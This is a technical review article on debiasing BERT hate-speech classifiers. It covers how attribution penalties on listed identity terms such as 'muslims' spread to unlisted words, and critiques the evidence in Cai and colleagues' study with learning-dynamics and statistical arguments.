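In the original experiment, plain BERT flagged more than a fifth of the newspaper articles. Removing the listed words more than halved that share but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. The strong penalty reduced false positives just as much and lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. The weak penalty reduced false positives less. Its F1 was 1.6 points higher than plain BERT's, but that difference is smaller than the variation between plain BERT's ten training runs.

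The reproduction gave lower scores for all three methods in the table that it covered, but ranked them in the same order. Purohit and colleagues disagreed with two of the original claims. They measured longer training times, but on slower hardware. They also disputed that the main advantage of the penalty over removal on Gab is higher recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds. Their own numbers support the original paper on this point, with recall of 66.21% for the weak penalty and 55.98% for removal, a wider gap than in the original. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty raised newspaper accuracy from 92.29% to 95.40% in the original but lowered it from 91.87% to 90.86% in the reproduction. They also lacked the time to repeat the SOC runs as often as they wanted, so neither difference is very reliable.

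These scores provide little evidence about unlisted words. Kennedy and colleagues selected only newspaper articles that contained a listed term.

### "Mosques", "muhammad" and "nitrous"

There is a trace of an indirect effect elsewhere in the paper. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average SOC score on the Gab test posts and published the top 20 before the penalty, with the number of places each word moved afterwards. They discuss the fall of the identity terms and the rise of words such as "poisoned" and "blamed". They do not discuss the unlisted words that fell:

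| Word | On the list? | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| muslim | yes | −1,855 |
| islam | yes | −882 |
| mexican | yes | −51 |
| muhammad | no | −635 |
| mosques | no | −260 |
| niro | no | −734 |
| nitrous | no | −597 |
| nuke | no | −129 |

The following interpretation of that table is not a finding of the paper. The drops for "muhammad" and "mosques" are consistent with the correction spreading from "muslim" and "islam" to words with related meanings. But "niro" (presumably the actor's surname) and "nitrous" also fell, though they are unrelated to any listed term. The two words related to Islam fell by an average of 448 places, and "niro", "nitrous" and "nuke" fell by an average of 487. Similarity of meaning therefore cannot be the only cause. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so another possible cause is that some of these words share a piece with a slur.

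The penalty may not have caused all of these changes in rank. The words were chosen because they ranked in the top 20 before the correction, so if the ranking is noisy, most of them would fall in any retrained model. Ranks also don't show the size of the change, since a word can drop hundreds of places when its score barely moves. The table doesn't include a second BERT trained without the penalty, which would have shown how much ranks shift by chance.

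### When the word is gone but the bias stays

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that deleting identity terms from the fine-tuning data did not prevent a pretrained classifier from being biased towards those terms. They removed every mention of the terms from the Wikipedia comments used to fine-tune RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, then tested the classifier on sentences that contained them. Its biases towards the different terms had a correlation of 0.93 with those of a classifier trained on the full data. Removal worked only when they skipped pretraining and started from random weights, where the correlation was 0.09.

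This is consistent with the large benefit from removal that Kennedy and colleagues found, because they also deleted the words from the test articles, so their classifier never scored them. In the later experiment, the fine-tuning data did not contain "gay", but the classifier still treated the word as toxic when tested on it. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had already learned from its pretraining text how people use the word.

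Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, proposed a more specific explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a hidden "gay" from the words around it, and to predict those words from "gay". Words that often appear near "gay" can then act as proxies for it. If fine-tuning teaches the classifier that these proxies are toxic, it also learns to associate "gay" with toxicity, even if "gay" never appears in the fine-tuning data. That would be an indirect effect in reverse, because training on other words would create a bias about the identity term.

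To find proxies, they measured how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

The score is 1 for words that always occur together, 0 for words that are independent and -1 for words that never occur together. Words that scored high with "muslim" included "islam" and "ummah", and those that scored high with "gay" included "homophobia", "lesbian" and several insults. Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT with different words masked and tested it on template sentences. The average false positive rate across identity terms was 7.31% with nothing masked, 7.69% with the identity terms masked, and 1.81% with the proxies masked too. Masking 30% of all words at random gave 7.72%, so the lower rate depended on which words they masked.

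The result fits the proxy explanation but doesn't prove it. Many of the words that accompanied "gay" were insults, and a classifier that never sees insults in training may become less likely to call anything toxic. Results on real comments offer some evidence of this. Masking the proxies cut the false positive rate from 3.55% to 1.69%, but average accuracy on comments with identity terms fell slightly, so the classifier must have missed more of the toxic ones.

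Co-occurrence also differs from similarity of meaning. Panda and colleagues point out that their method can miss a proxy that replaces an identity term instead of appearing beside it. Near-synonyms are often used this way, because a writer who has used one has less need of the other.

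## 2022: an experiment finds that unlisted words change too

Most of the correction methods from 2018 to 2021 relied on people to choose the identity terms. Cai and colleagues objected that annotators can overlook a word that the classifier misuses, or list one that it treats as neutral. The misused words also vary between datasets, and even between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Cai and colleagues therefore built a detector that chooses the words while the classifier trains. They found the indirect effect when they examined words that people had listed but the detector had missed.

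### How the detector chooses words

The detector looks for words that cause false positives. Computing every word's SOC score throughout training would take too long, so the detector starts with a cheaper quantity, the false positive proportion (FPP):

$$\mathrm{FPP}_w=\frac{FP_w}{FP_w+FN_w+TP_w+TN_w}$$

Here *FP* is the number of false positives that contain the word *w*. The denominator is the total number of posts containing *w*: false positives, hateful posts the classifier misses (*FN*), hateful posts it catches (*TP*) and harmless posts it passes (*TN*).

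The more familiar false positive rate excludes hateful posts from the denominator. Suppose 50 posts contain "transgender", 30 of them hateful and 20 harmless, and the classifier flags all 50. The false positive rate is 20/20, or 100%, but the FPP is 20/50, or 40%.

A word becomes a candidate when its FPP exceeds 0.65. The detector checks this every 50 iterations (updates of the model's weights) and requires at least seven records in a window of ten, which excludes words that the classifier misuses only briefly. About 60 of BERT's 30,000 tokens (0.2%) passed this filter.

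A word can have a high FPP without causing the classifier's errors. If "ramadan" and "muslims" appeared only in the same posts, they would have the same FPP even if the classifier ignored "ramadan". The detector therefore computes SOC attribution scores for the candidates and lists only those above 0.45. The classifier's output runs from 0 to 1, so a word at this threshold raises that output by nearly half the scale on average. Cai and colleagues chose both thresholds by trying different combinations.

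They also offer a proof that a word whose average attribution in misclassified posts exceeds a threshold must have an FPP above the same threshold. The proof has a gap because it moves from misclassified posts to all posts containing the word. Suppose a word appears in 100 harmless posts and the classifier wrongly flags just one, in which deleting the word lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2. The word's average attribution in misclassified posts is 0.7, but its FPP is 0.01. Using the FPP as a first filter can therefore miss words that the classifier misuses.

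### Three stages of training

Training lasts 3,000 iterations, divided into three equal stages. In the first, which Cai and colleagues call the vanilla stage, the classifier trains normally and the detector builds its list. A word stays on the list even if its attribution later falls. In the correction stage, the list no longer changes, and training penalises the attribution of the listed words. The stabilisation stage drops the penalty, which may improve the classifier's detection of hate but may also let some of the bias return.

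During the correction stage, the training loss is

$$L_E=L+\lambda\sum_{w\in W}|\hat y-y|\;\phi(w)^2$$

where *L* is the ordinary classification loss, *W* is the list, φ(*w*) is the SOC score and λ, set to 0.1, is the strength of the penalty. The formula differs from the penalty that Kennedy and colleagues used in 2020 only in the factor |*ŷ* − *y*|, the gap between the predicted label and the correct one. The gap is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. A listed word with an attribution of 0.6 adds 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 to the loss in a misclassified post and nothing in a correctly classified one. The classifier can therefore go on relying on "muslims" wherever this leads to the right answer.

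### Results on Gab

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a collection of 27,655 posts from Gab. According to *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022), at least three people had labelled each post. The training set had 22,036 posts, of which 1,941 were hateful, and the test set had 2,755, of which 264 were hateful.

They compared staged correction with plain BERT and with the method of Kennedy and colleagues, which penalises 25 manually chosen words throughout training. Both alternatives were trained for 3,000 iterations. The table gives averages over ten runs. The first four columns of figures are percentages from the paper, and the last two are numbers of test posts, calculated from the accuracy and recall.

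| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positives | Missed hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 87.96 | 48.59 | 41.47 | 59.17 | 224 | 108 |
| Manual list, penalty throughout | 86.85 | 44.88 | 37.85 | 55.83 | 246 | 117 |
| Staged: after vanilla stage | 86.31 | 48.45 | 38.02 | 67.10 | 290 | 87 |
| Staged: after correction | 88.93 | 47.18 | 43.71 | 51.73 | 178 | 127 |
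| Staged: after stabilisation | 89.06 | 48.02 | 45.08 | 52.53 | 176 | 125 |

Staged correction ended with the highest accuracy, but accuracy means little here because so few of the test posts are hateful. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 90.4%. On F1, a more informative measure, staged correction scored slightly below plain BERT, by less than the typical variation between runs. The corrected classifier flagged about 48 fewer harmless posts than plain BERT but missed about 17 more hateful ones.

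The manual list scored clearly lower on F1 than staged correction. Cai and colleagues suggest that penalising the words throughout training keeps the classifier from reaching a good solution. However, the two methods differ in which words they list, when they apply the penalty and whether they penalise correct predictions, so the result doesn't show which of these differences matters.

It also conflicts with earlier results. A penalty of the same strength raised F1 on Gab in Kennedy and colleagues' experiments and in Purohit and colleagues' rerun, but here it lowered F1 by 3.7 points. F1 was also much higher in those studies, above 60 with the penalty. One likely reason is that hateful posts made up 23% of their test set but less than 10% of this one, and high precision is harder to achieve when hateful posts are rarer.

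Cai and colleagues judged fairness by the FPP. For the words on the detector's list, the average FPP fell almost to zero by the end of training. With the manual list, it was about 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for the same words in an uncorrected model. The averages for the two lists cover different words, and the study had no separate test set like the newspaper articles Kennedy and colleagues used.

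### The words that the detector missed

The detector chose 32 words, including 12 of the 25 on the manual list:

| Chosen by | Words |
|---|---|
| Both | muslim, muslims, islam, islamic, jew, jews, jewish, gay, white, whites, black, blacks |
| Detector only | immigrant, immigrants, migrants, left, leftist, liberal, liberals, democrats, communist, african, racist, nazi, corrupt, traitor, homo, rap, slave, terrorist, fucking, gender |
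| People only | woman, women, democrat, allah, lesbian, transgender, brown, race, mexican, religion, homosexual, homosexuality, africans |

Some of the 13 words that only people had chosen, such as "race" and "brown", had low attributions, so the detector correctly left them out. Others, such as "homosexual" and "transgender", had high attributions but a low FPP. Cai and colleagues explain that the classifier's reliance on these words mostly led to correct predictions, because the posts were hateful. Such omissions are unavoidable because a word's FPP cannot exceed 0.65 if more than 35% of the posts containing it are hateful, even if the classifier flags every harmless post that mentions it.

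When the correction stage began, the average attribution of the listed words dropped sharply, and that of the missed words dropped too. The attributions of "homosexual" and "transgender" fell by more than 50%, although no penalty applied to either word. Cai and colleagues proposed that the correction affected the missed words because they were similar in meaning to the listed ones, and BERT represents similar tokens with similar embeddings.

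Many of the missed words are closely related to a listed word: "homosexual" to "gay", "africans" to "african" and "democrat" to "democrats". But a drop of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how far the attributions would have fallen without a correction. In testing, the classifier produced about 290 false positives after 1,000 ordinary iterations, and plain BERT, trained for 3,000 iterations with no penalty, produced 224. Longer training alone might therefore account for more than half of the reduction from 290 to 176. The estimate is rough because Cai and colleagues saved the best model from each stage instead of the last one. Still, plain BERT flagged fewer posts as training went on, and its attributions for words like "homosexual" may well have fallen too.

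### Six corrected words and six uncorrected ones

With 32 corrected words, it is hard to tell which ones affected a given unlisted word. In a follow-up experiment, Cai and colleagues therefore raised both of the detector's thresholds until only six words remained on the list: "muslims", "islam", "jews", "communist", "racist" and "homo". Words such as "islamic", which the detector had listed in the main experiment, were now unlisted. They then picked six uncorrected words from the manual list according to their cosine similarity to the corrected ones. Three were highly similar to several corrected words, two were moderately similar to one, and one was dissimilar to all of them.

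They tracked the attribution of all 12 words during training and calculated how strongly the changes in each word's attribution correlated with those in every other word's. This gives a 12-by-12 matrix of correlations, which they set beside a matrix of the cosine similarities between the same words. The six corrected words correlated strongly with one another, as expected, since the penalty pushed all of them down together. The results for the other six were as follows:

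| Uncorrected word | Cosine similarity to corrected words | On the 32-word list in the main experiment? | Correlation of attribution changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| muslim, islamic, jewish | high for at least two | yes | strong |
| black | medium for one | yes | weaker |
| homosexuality | medium for one | no | weaker |
| race | low for all | no | weaker |

Cai and colleagues concluded that suppressing a word's attribution has a similar effect on words with related meanings. The best evidence in the paper is the graded pattern, in which "islamic" followed the corrected words more closely than "black" and "race" did. If the correction had simply made the classifier more cautious about every word, all three should have followed equally closely.

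However, the pattern is based on very few words. The matrix contains 36 pairs of a corrected and an uncorrected word, but they all come from the same 12 curves, so they are not 36 independent observations. There are effectively only six cases for testing whether similarity matters. Cai and colleagues chose these six themselves and report no statistical test of how well the two matrices agree.

Some of the weaker correlations may simply reflect noise. Cai and colleagues had found that the classifier treated "race" as nearly neutral even without a correction. Because the word had almost no attribution to reduce, its curve would consist mostly of random fluctuations, which correlate weakly with anything. "Race" was the only clearly dissimilar word, so the experiment lacked a good control. The detector had not listed "homosexuality" either.

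The remaining word, "black", was on the detector's list in the main experiment, so it must have had a high attribution there. The contrast between "black" and the three close neighbours is harder to explain away, but it involves only one word. "Black" is also common, and Zhou and colleagues found that cosine in BERT understates the similarity of common words. A better control group would have been several words with high attributions and no relation to religion, such as swear words.

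### Correlation between training curves

Correlating two curves over time has a well-known pitfall. If both curves follow the same trend, they correlate strongly even if they have no other connection. Here is a made-up example of two words' attributions, with the correction starting just after iteration 1,000:

| Iteration | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
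| First word | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second word | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The correlation between the two words is 0.97 over all six measurements, but within each stage it is −1, meaning that they move in exactly opposite directions. The high overall correlation comes entirely from both words dropping at the same moment. That shared drop could be the indirect effect, but any other change to the classifier that made both words drop at that moment would produce the same correlation.

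Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. In 1926 Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England, both of which had been falling for decades. In *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016), Wu, You and Zou simulated 10,000 pairs of unrelated series, each with 50 values and a steady upward trend. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raised one for every pair. When they included the trend in the analysis, false alarms fell to about 5%. The same approach works for sudden breaks if the analysis includes them. In staged training one such break is known in advance, because the penalty starts at iteration 1,000.

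More frequent measurements would not necessarily help, because each state of a model builds on the one before, so successive attributions are not independent. The extreme case is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. Zhu and Xie (2026) recount in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* that the correlation coefficient for two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long the series are. They also examined distance correlation, which also picks up non-linear relationships. A common significance test for it shuffles the time points of one series and checks whether the correlation disappears. They proved that, as the series get longer, this test becomes almost certain to give a significant result for two unrelated random walks. Training curves are not pure random walks, but the result is a reason not to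 treat each measurement as new evidence.

Cai and colleagues report correlations between "changes" in attribution, which could mean the attributions over time or the differences from one measurement to the next. Using differences would remove a slow trend but not the sudden drop at iteration 1,000. Either way, the obvious check is to calculate the same matrix for a classifier trained without the penalty. If "islamic" followed "muslims" just as closely there, the correlation would reflect how BERT learns about related words, not the effect of the correction. Cai and colleagues report no such comparison, although they had trained ten uncorrected models for the main experiment.

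A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the example above, the first word lost more than three quarters of its attribution and the second about a third. If the second word's loss and fluctuations had all been a hundredth as large, the correlation would be the same. The strong correlation for "islamic" therefore shows that its curve had a similar shape to those of the corrected words, but not how much its attribution fell.

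Cai and colleagues also claim that indirect effects from several corrected words can reinforce one another. Their example is "islamic", which is close to both "muslims" and "islam". But the three uncorrected words with strong correlations were all highly similar to at least two corrected words, and no uncorrected word was highly similar to just one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number of similar corrected words from the effect of how similar they are. To separate them, one could compare four runs that correct only "muslims", only "islam", both, and neither. If the attribution of "islamic" fell by 0.10 more than in the uncorrected run when only "muslims" was corrected, and by 0.08 more when only "islam" was, then correcting both would make it fall by 0.18 more if the effects simply add up.

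Even a convincing link between cosine similarity and attribution would not show that similarity is the cause. Similar words also tend to appear in the same posts, and training on those posts could change how the model treats both words.

### Lower attribution and less bias

The follow-up measured attribution, which is how much a classifier relies on a given word, but a classifier can rely less on a word without treating posts about the group more fairly. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested how well attribution tracks fairness in BERT and several newer models. They measured unfairness by swapping the group named in a comment, for example replacing "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the model's score changed.

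Penalising attribution during training reduced several kinds of bias. Within a single model, the attribution of an identity term also helped identify unfair predictions. But when Wang and colleagues ranked ordinary and debiased versions of a model by the average attribution of identity terms, the ranking did not reliably show which version was fairest. They suggest that debiasing can alter the attributions, which makes comparisons between a model and its debiased version less trustworthy.

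The follow-up by Cai and colleagues depends on this kind of comparison because it tracks a word's attribution before and after the correction. They used SOC, which Wang and colleagues did not test, so the warning may apply less strongly. But the same problem may also appear in Cai and colleagues' own results. During the stabilisation stage, the average attribution of the corrected words rose again slightly while their FPP continued to fall. FPP is closer to what matters to users. Cai and colleagues plotted it for the missed words in the main experiment, but the follow-up relies on attribution alone.

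All of this evidence comes from one model, BERT, and one unusual social network, Gab. Gab has an exceptionally high rate of hate speech, so words like "muslims" and "islamic" probably have more similar associations there than in most text. BERT is also an old model. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined four current language models, which correctly classified between 95% and 97% of a standard set of test sentences, averaged over hateful and harmless ones. Changing only the identity term still reversed the classification of 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. The bias that Cai and colleagues set out to correct is therefore smaller but has not disappeared, and we can't tell from their experiment whether a correction would spread in the same way in newer models.

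### Two lessons about word lists

Cai and colleagues drew two lessons from the indirect effect. The first is that correcting the words on a list also corrects some words that aren't on it. Their detector found only 12 of the 25 manually chosen words, but they argue that its real coverage was better because the correction also reached words like "transgender". If they are right, this spread is useful, because a classifier should not treat "transgender" as evidence of hate.

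The second lesson is that lists should be short. Each additional word can change how the classifier treats related words, some of which it may need to recognise hate. The detector's list, for example, includes "nazi", "terrorist" and "traitor", which are often insults. Suppressing them could also weaken the classifier's response to similar insults that are not on the list.

Cai and colleagues' experiments provide little support for this second lesson. The detector's list had 32 words and the manual list had 25, yet the classifier trained with the longer list had the higher F1. They never varied the length of the list alone, and they give no detection scores for the six-word version. Recall fell from 59% with plain BERT to about 53% with staged correction, but penalising the listed words could have caused this directly. None of the six uncorrected words in the follow-up was an insult or a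 slur, so it could not have detected the harm that short lists are supposed to prevent.

They also recommended starting from embeddings in which identity terms are far from emotionally charged words, so that a later correction has fewer side effects. This would be hard to do with the methods available for word vectors, since Gonen and Goldberg had shown that biased words still cluster together after debiasing.

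## Why training on one word can move another

The indirect effect depends on both how similar the words' embeddings are and which of the model's parameters the correction changes. Cai and colleagues attributed it to similar embeddings, but similarity can't produce the effect alone.

### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a classifier scores one word at a time. Each word *v* has an embedding *e*ᵥ, and the classifier takes its dot product with a weight vector *u* that it uses for every word:

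$$s(v)=u\cdot e_v$$

A positive score is evidence of hate, and a negative score is evidence against it. To correct a word *w*, an engineer adds the penalty λs(*w*)² to the training loss, a simplified version of the attribution penalties of 2019 to 2022. Training then takes small steps of size η in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. It can change the word's own embedding, the shared weights, or both:

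$$e_w\leftarrow e_w-2\eta\lambda\,s(w)\,u\qquad\qquad u\leftarrow u-2\eta\lambda\,s(w)\,e_w$$

If training changes only the embedding of *w*, every other word keeps its score, even if its embedding is very similar to that of *w*. The same is true when you edit a single static vector.

If training changes only *u*, the score of every word can change:

$$\Delta s(v)=-2\eta\lambda\,s(w)\;e_w\cdot e_v$$

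When all embeddings have length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity, and for *w* itself it is 1. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.8 therefore loses 80% as much as the corrected word. Every step moves *u* along the same line, so this proportion also holds for the correction as a whole. If the score of the corrected word falls from 0.6 to 0, the other scores change as follows:

| Word | Cosine with corrected word | Score before | Change | Score after |
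|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected word | 1 | 0.6 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Strongly biased neighbour | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Mildly biased neighbour | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.48 | −0.38 |
| Distant word | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.44 |

The strongly biased neighbour benefits because its bias almost disappears, even though nobody listed it for correction. The mildly biased neighbour's score falls by the same amount, because the drop depends on its similarity to the corrected word and on that word's bias, not on its own bias. Its score is now negative, so the classifier treats it as evidence against hate. If the classifier adds up the scores of the words in a post, an insult that scores 0.3 next to this neighbour gives a total of −0.08, and the classifier lets the post through.

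The penalty pulls the corrected word's score towards zero whether the score is positive or negative, but it doesn't do this for unlisted words. In real training, the ordinary classification loss gives unlisted words some protection against being pushed too low. If the training data contain enough hateful posts with the mildly biased word, the loss from misclassifying those posts will push the word's score back up. Rare words have less of this protection.

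Engineers usually train the embeddings and the shared weights together, and the part of the correction that goes into the embedding of *w* doesn't affect other words. If *u* and that embedding both start with length 1, the strongly biased neighbour ends at about 0.25 instead of 0.02. When only *u* changes, a neighbour's share of the correction is its cosine with *w* multiplied by the ratio of its embedding's length to that of *w*, so a neighbour with a long embedding and a moderate cosine can move as much as one with a short embedding and a high cosine.

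### Two corrected words

Now suppose the engineer corrects "muslims" and "islam" together, and both start with a score of *s*. At each step, their effects on "islamic" add up. Over the whole correction, if only *u* changes, "islamic" loses

$$\frac{s\,(a+b)}{1+c}$$

where *a* and *b* are its cosines with the two corrected words and *c* is their cosine with each other.

If the two corrected words are unrelated (*c* = 0) and each has a cosine of 0.6 with "islamic", correcting either one alone lowers the score of "islamic" by 0.36, and correcting both lowers it by 0.72. But the corrected words here, "muslims" and "islam", are close to each other. With *c* = 0.7 and cosines of 0.8 with "islamic", either correction alone lowers the score by 0.48, and both together lower it by only 0.56. This is because correcting "muslims" already reduces the score of "islam" from 0.6 to 0.18, so the second penalty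 has little left to remove.

Cai and colleagues' claim that overlapping effects reinforce each other is therefore plausible, but the extra effect on "islamic" may be small. Training on a long list of near-synonyms may also do less damage than you would expect from its length. But training on words that are unrelated to one another and all somewhat similar to one other word could greatly change how the model treats that word.

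### From the hand-solved case to any network

A real classifier has millions of weights and doesn't score words one by one. The same reasoning still works for a single small step. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of a text *x*, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be its gradient, a list with one number per weight that records how much the score rises when that weight increases. If training penalises λ*f*(*w*)² on a text *w*, the score of another text *v* changes by about

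$$\Delta f(v)\approx-2\eta\lambda\,f(w)\;\nabla f(v)\cdot\nabla f(w)$$

More generally, the change in *f*(*v*) is minus the step size times the dot product of the gradient of *f*(*v*) and the gradient of the loss on *w*. The dot product is large when the gradients are similar, meaning that both scores depend on the same weights in the same direction. In the hand-solved case, where only *u* is trained, the gradient of s(*v*) is the embedding of *v*, so gradient similarity and embedding similarity are the same. To track a word's attribution instead of a text's score, one can replace *f* with φ throughout.

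Researchers call the study of such effects learning dynamics. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used it to propose an explanation for one kind of hallucination, where a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the formula in full and illustrates it with handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made a network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed how it classified a 0. The influence was slightly asymmetric, so learning from a 4 could affect a 9 more than learning from a 9 affected a 4. Likewise, correcting "muslims" may affect "islamic" more or less than correcting "islamic" would affect "muslims".

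The formula ignores terms proportional to the square of the step size. These terms are negligible for one small step but can build up over a long run, and the gradients also change as the model learns. In Ren's digit experiment, the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable after early training. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the initial drop in the penalty took fewer than 100 iterations, so gradients measured just before the correction might predict much of what followed.

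### Why embedding similarity is only a proxy

In BERT, cosines between word embeddings can be a poor guide to gradient similarity. If engineers freeze the network and train only the classifier head, the gradient for a post is its output vector *h*. The gradient similarity between two posts is then the similarity between their output vectors, each of which depends on every word in its post. If the layers below are also trained, each of them contributes to the similarity too.

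*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) works out these contributions for language models that generate text. In its approximation, the similarity of two texts at every layer contributes. The table of input vectors contributes separately, and only through tokens that both texts contain. The closeness of the input vectors for "muslims" and "islamic" still matters because the shared layers receive those vectors, but it is only one of many factors.

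Ren and colleagues also tested how well different measures identify the training examples relevant to a given target example, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Embedding similarity scored about 0.55 on each of two controlled tasks. Three established gradient-based methods scored between 0.79 and 0.99, and their approximation scored almost exactly 1. Examples counted as relevant if they came from the same task as the target, so this is not a direct test of how much training on one example changes the model's response to another.

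In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) calculated the cosine between the embeddings and the cosine between the gradients in Meta's Llama-2-7B for 500 pairs of sentences, and found that the two measures of similarity correlated poorly. Sentences with similar meanings can push a model's weights in different directions, and unrelated sentences can push them in similar directions.

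The problem may be smaller for hate-speech classifiers than these results suggest. Two posts that differ only in whether they contain "muslims" or "islamic" share most of their text, and the classifier performs the same task on both, so embedding similarity could work better there than for arbitrary sentences. Cai and colleagues did not measure gradient similarity, so their graded pattern can't show whether it does.

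Recent work on token entanglement is closer to the hand-solved case. The idea came from attempts to explain subliminal learning, in which a model fine-tuned on lists of numbers from another model that prefers owls can come to prefer owls too. One proposed explanation is that some number tokens and animal tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. A text-generating model has an output vector for each token and computes the token's score from the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state.

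*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a student model to imitate a teacher with a favourite digit. It then replaced the digit's output vector in the student with vectors of varying similarity to the digit's neighbours. The more similar the replacement, the more training had raised its score (a rank correlation of 0.73 over 27 vectors). Replacements with no such similarity gained no preference. Because only the output vector differed, this is good evidence that similarity can cause an effect to spread, at least in the last layer and for digits.

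A similar test for identity terms would still need to check the model's behaviour. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes how close two tokens are in the vocabulary from whether changing the model's internal state for one token alters its output for the other, and warns against inferring either from the other.

### Where in the network the effect travels

If a correction mainly changed the early layers, the similarity of individual words would matter most, whereas changes mainly to the top layers would make the similarity of whole posts matter more. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) provides some evidence on which layers a gender-bias correction changes in GPT-2.

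The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The engineer said that" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. Replacing "engineer" with "woman" raises the probability of "she". To find out which parts of the network carry this effect, they used causal mediation analysis, setting individual neurons to the values they would have had with "woman" and leaving the rest alone. They repeated the analysis on models debiased by swapping gendered words in the training text or by randomly switching off more of the network during training (dropout), and on models fine-tuned to detect toxic comments.

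Jeoung and Diesner measured how much each neuron affected a model's choice between "she" and "he". The neurons with the strongest effect were concentrated in the first two layers, including the word embeddings, and their effect also changed most after debiasing and fine-tuning. This is partly to be expected, because a large effect has more room to shrink. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers, but they measured how far the vectors moved, so the two results don't conflict.

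Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's treatment of gendered words far more than a debiasing method does. The average response to the swapped word fell from 2.87 in the original model to 2.05 after debiasing with gender swapping and 1.86 with dropout. It fell to 0.12 after fine-tuning on toxic comments without any debiasing. Jeoung and Diesner tested small models and methods that act on many words at once, so their results don't show which layers a penalty on "muslims" would change.

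### Between which groups it might travel

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how well a classifier trained on hate against one group recognises hate against another. They combined posts and comments from four datasets, built separate collections for ten target groups, and trained a smaller version of BERT on each. F1 was often above 70 when the training and test posts targeted the same group, but often below 40 when they targeted different groups.

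Classifiers trained on hate against the same type of identity behaved alike, whether that type was religion, race and ethnicity, or gender and sexuality. Those trained on racial or religious hate did especially badly on hate related to gender and sexuality. They transferred better between race and religion, and Yoder and colleagues suggest this is because people who write hateful posts blur the two, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised mattered less.

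If corrections transfer between groups the way hate detection does, correcting "muslims" should affect "jews" more than it affects "women". But a classifier also learns vocabulary specific to one target. Words typical of hate against Muslims and Arabs included "terrorist" and "bomb", while "oven" and "gas" were typical of hate against Jews. Hate detection may transfer poorly because such words are missing from posts about other groups. A correction that lowers the attribution of "muslims" need not change how the classifier treats these words, so how well hate detection transfers is only indirect evidence of how a correction will transfer.

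### Other reasons why an unlisted word might change

If a corrected word and an unlisted one share a token, or word piece, training can change that token's input vector and so affect both words, whatever they mean. This is unlikely to explain the changes in Cai and colleagues' follow-up, because they note that the words they compared have different tokens. It remains possible for rarer words and for models that split words differently.

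Identity terms also tend to appear in the same posts. When a training step penalises reliance on "muslims" in a post that also contains "islamic", it changes weights that process both words, and the ordinary classification loss trains on the whole post. The two words could therefore move together even if their embeddings were quite different. Shared posts can also have the opposite effect. The penalty only requires that deleting "muslims" make little difference to the score. If the post is hateful, the classification loss still pushes the score up, so the classifier may come to rely less on "muslims" and more on "islamic".

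This overlap can especially distort the FPP. If "muslims" loses its influence and the classifier therefore stops wrongly flagging a post, that false positive disappears from the count for every word in the post. Some of the improvement in FPP for unlisted words may therefore come from posts that also contained a listed one.

Finally, the correction may make the classifier less likely to predict hate in any post. Classifiers usually add a constant, called a bias term, to every score. If the hand-solved classifier has one and training adjusts it together with *u*, lowering the corrected word's score from 0.6 to 0 also lowers the score of a neighbour with a cosine of 0.8 by 0.54. The score of a word with a cosine of 0.1 falls by 0.33 instead of 0.06, mostly because the constant is lower.

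The gradient similarity formula also predicts a general fall like this whenever all texts depend on some of the same weights in the same direction. Ren and colleagues found that the internal vectors of different texts usually have positive dot products, so we should expect some effect on unrelated text. We can therefore claim that a correction spreads to related words only if they change more than unrelated text does.

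Cai and colleagues' results show signs of a general fall in hateful predictions. Judging by their accuracy and recall figures, the classifier flagged about 467 test posts as hateful before the correction stage and about 315 after it. Plain BERT ended at about 380, so longer training probably explains only part of the fall.

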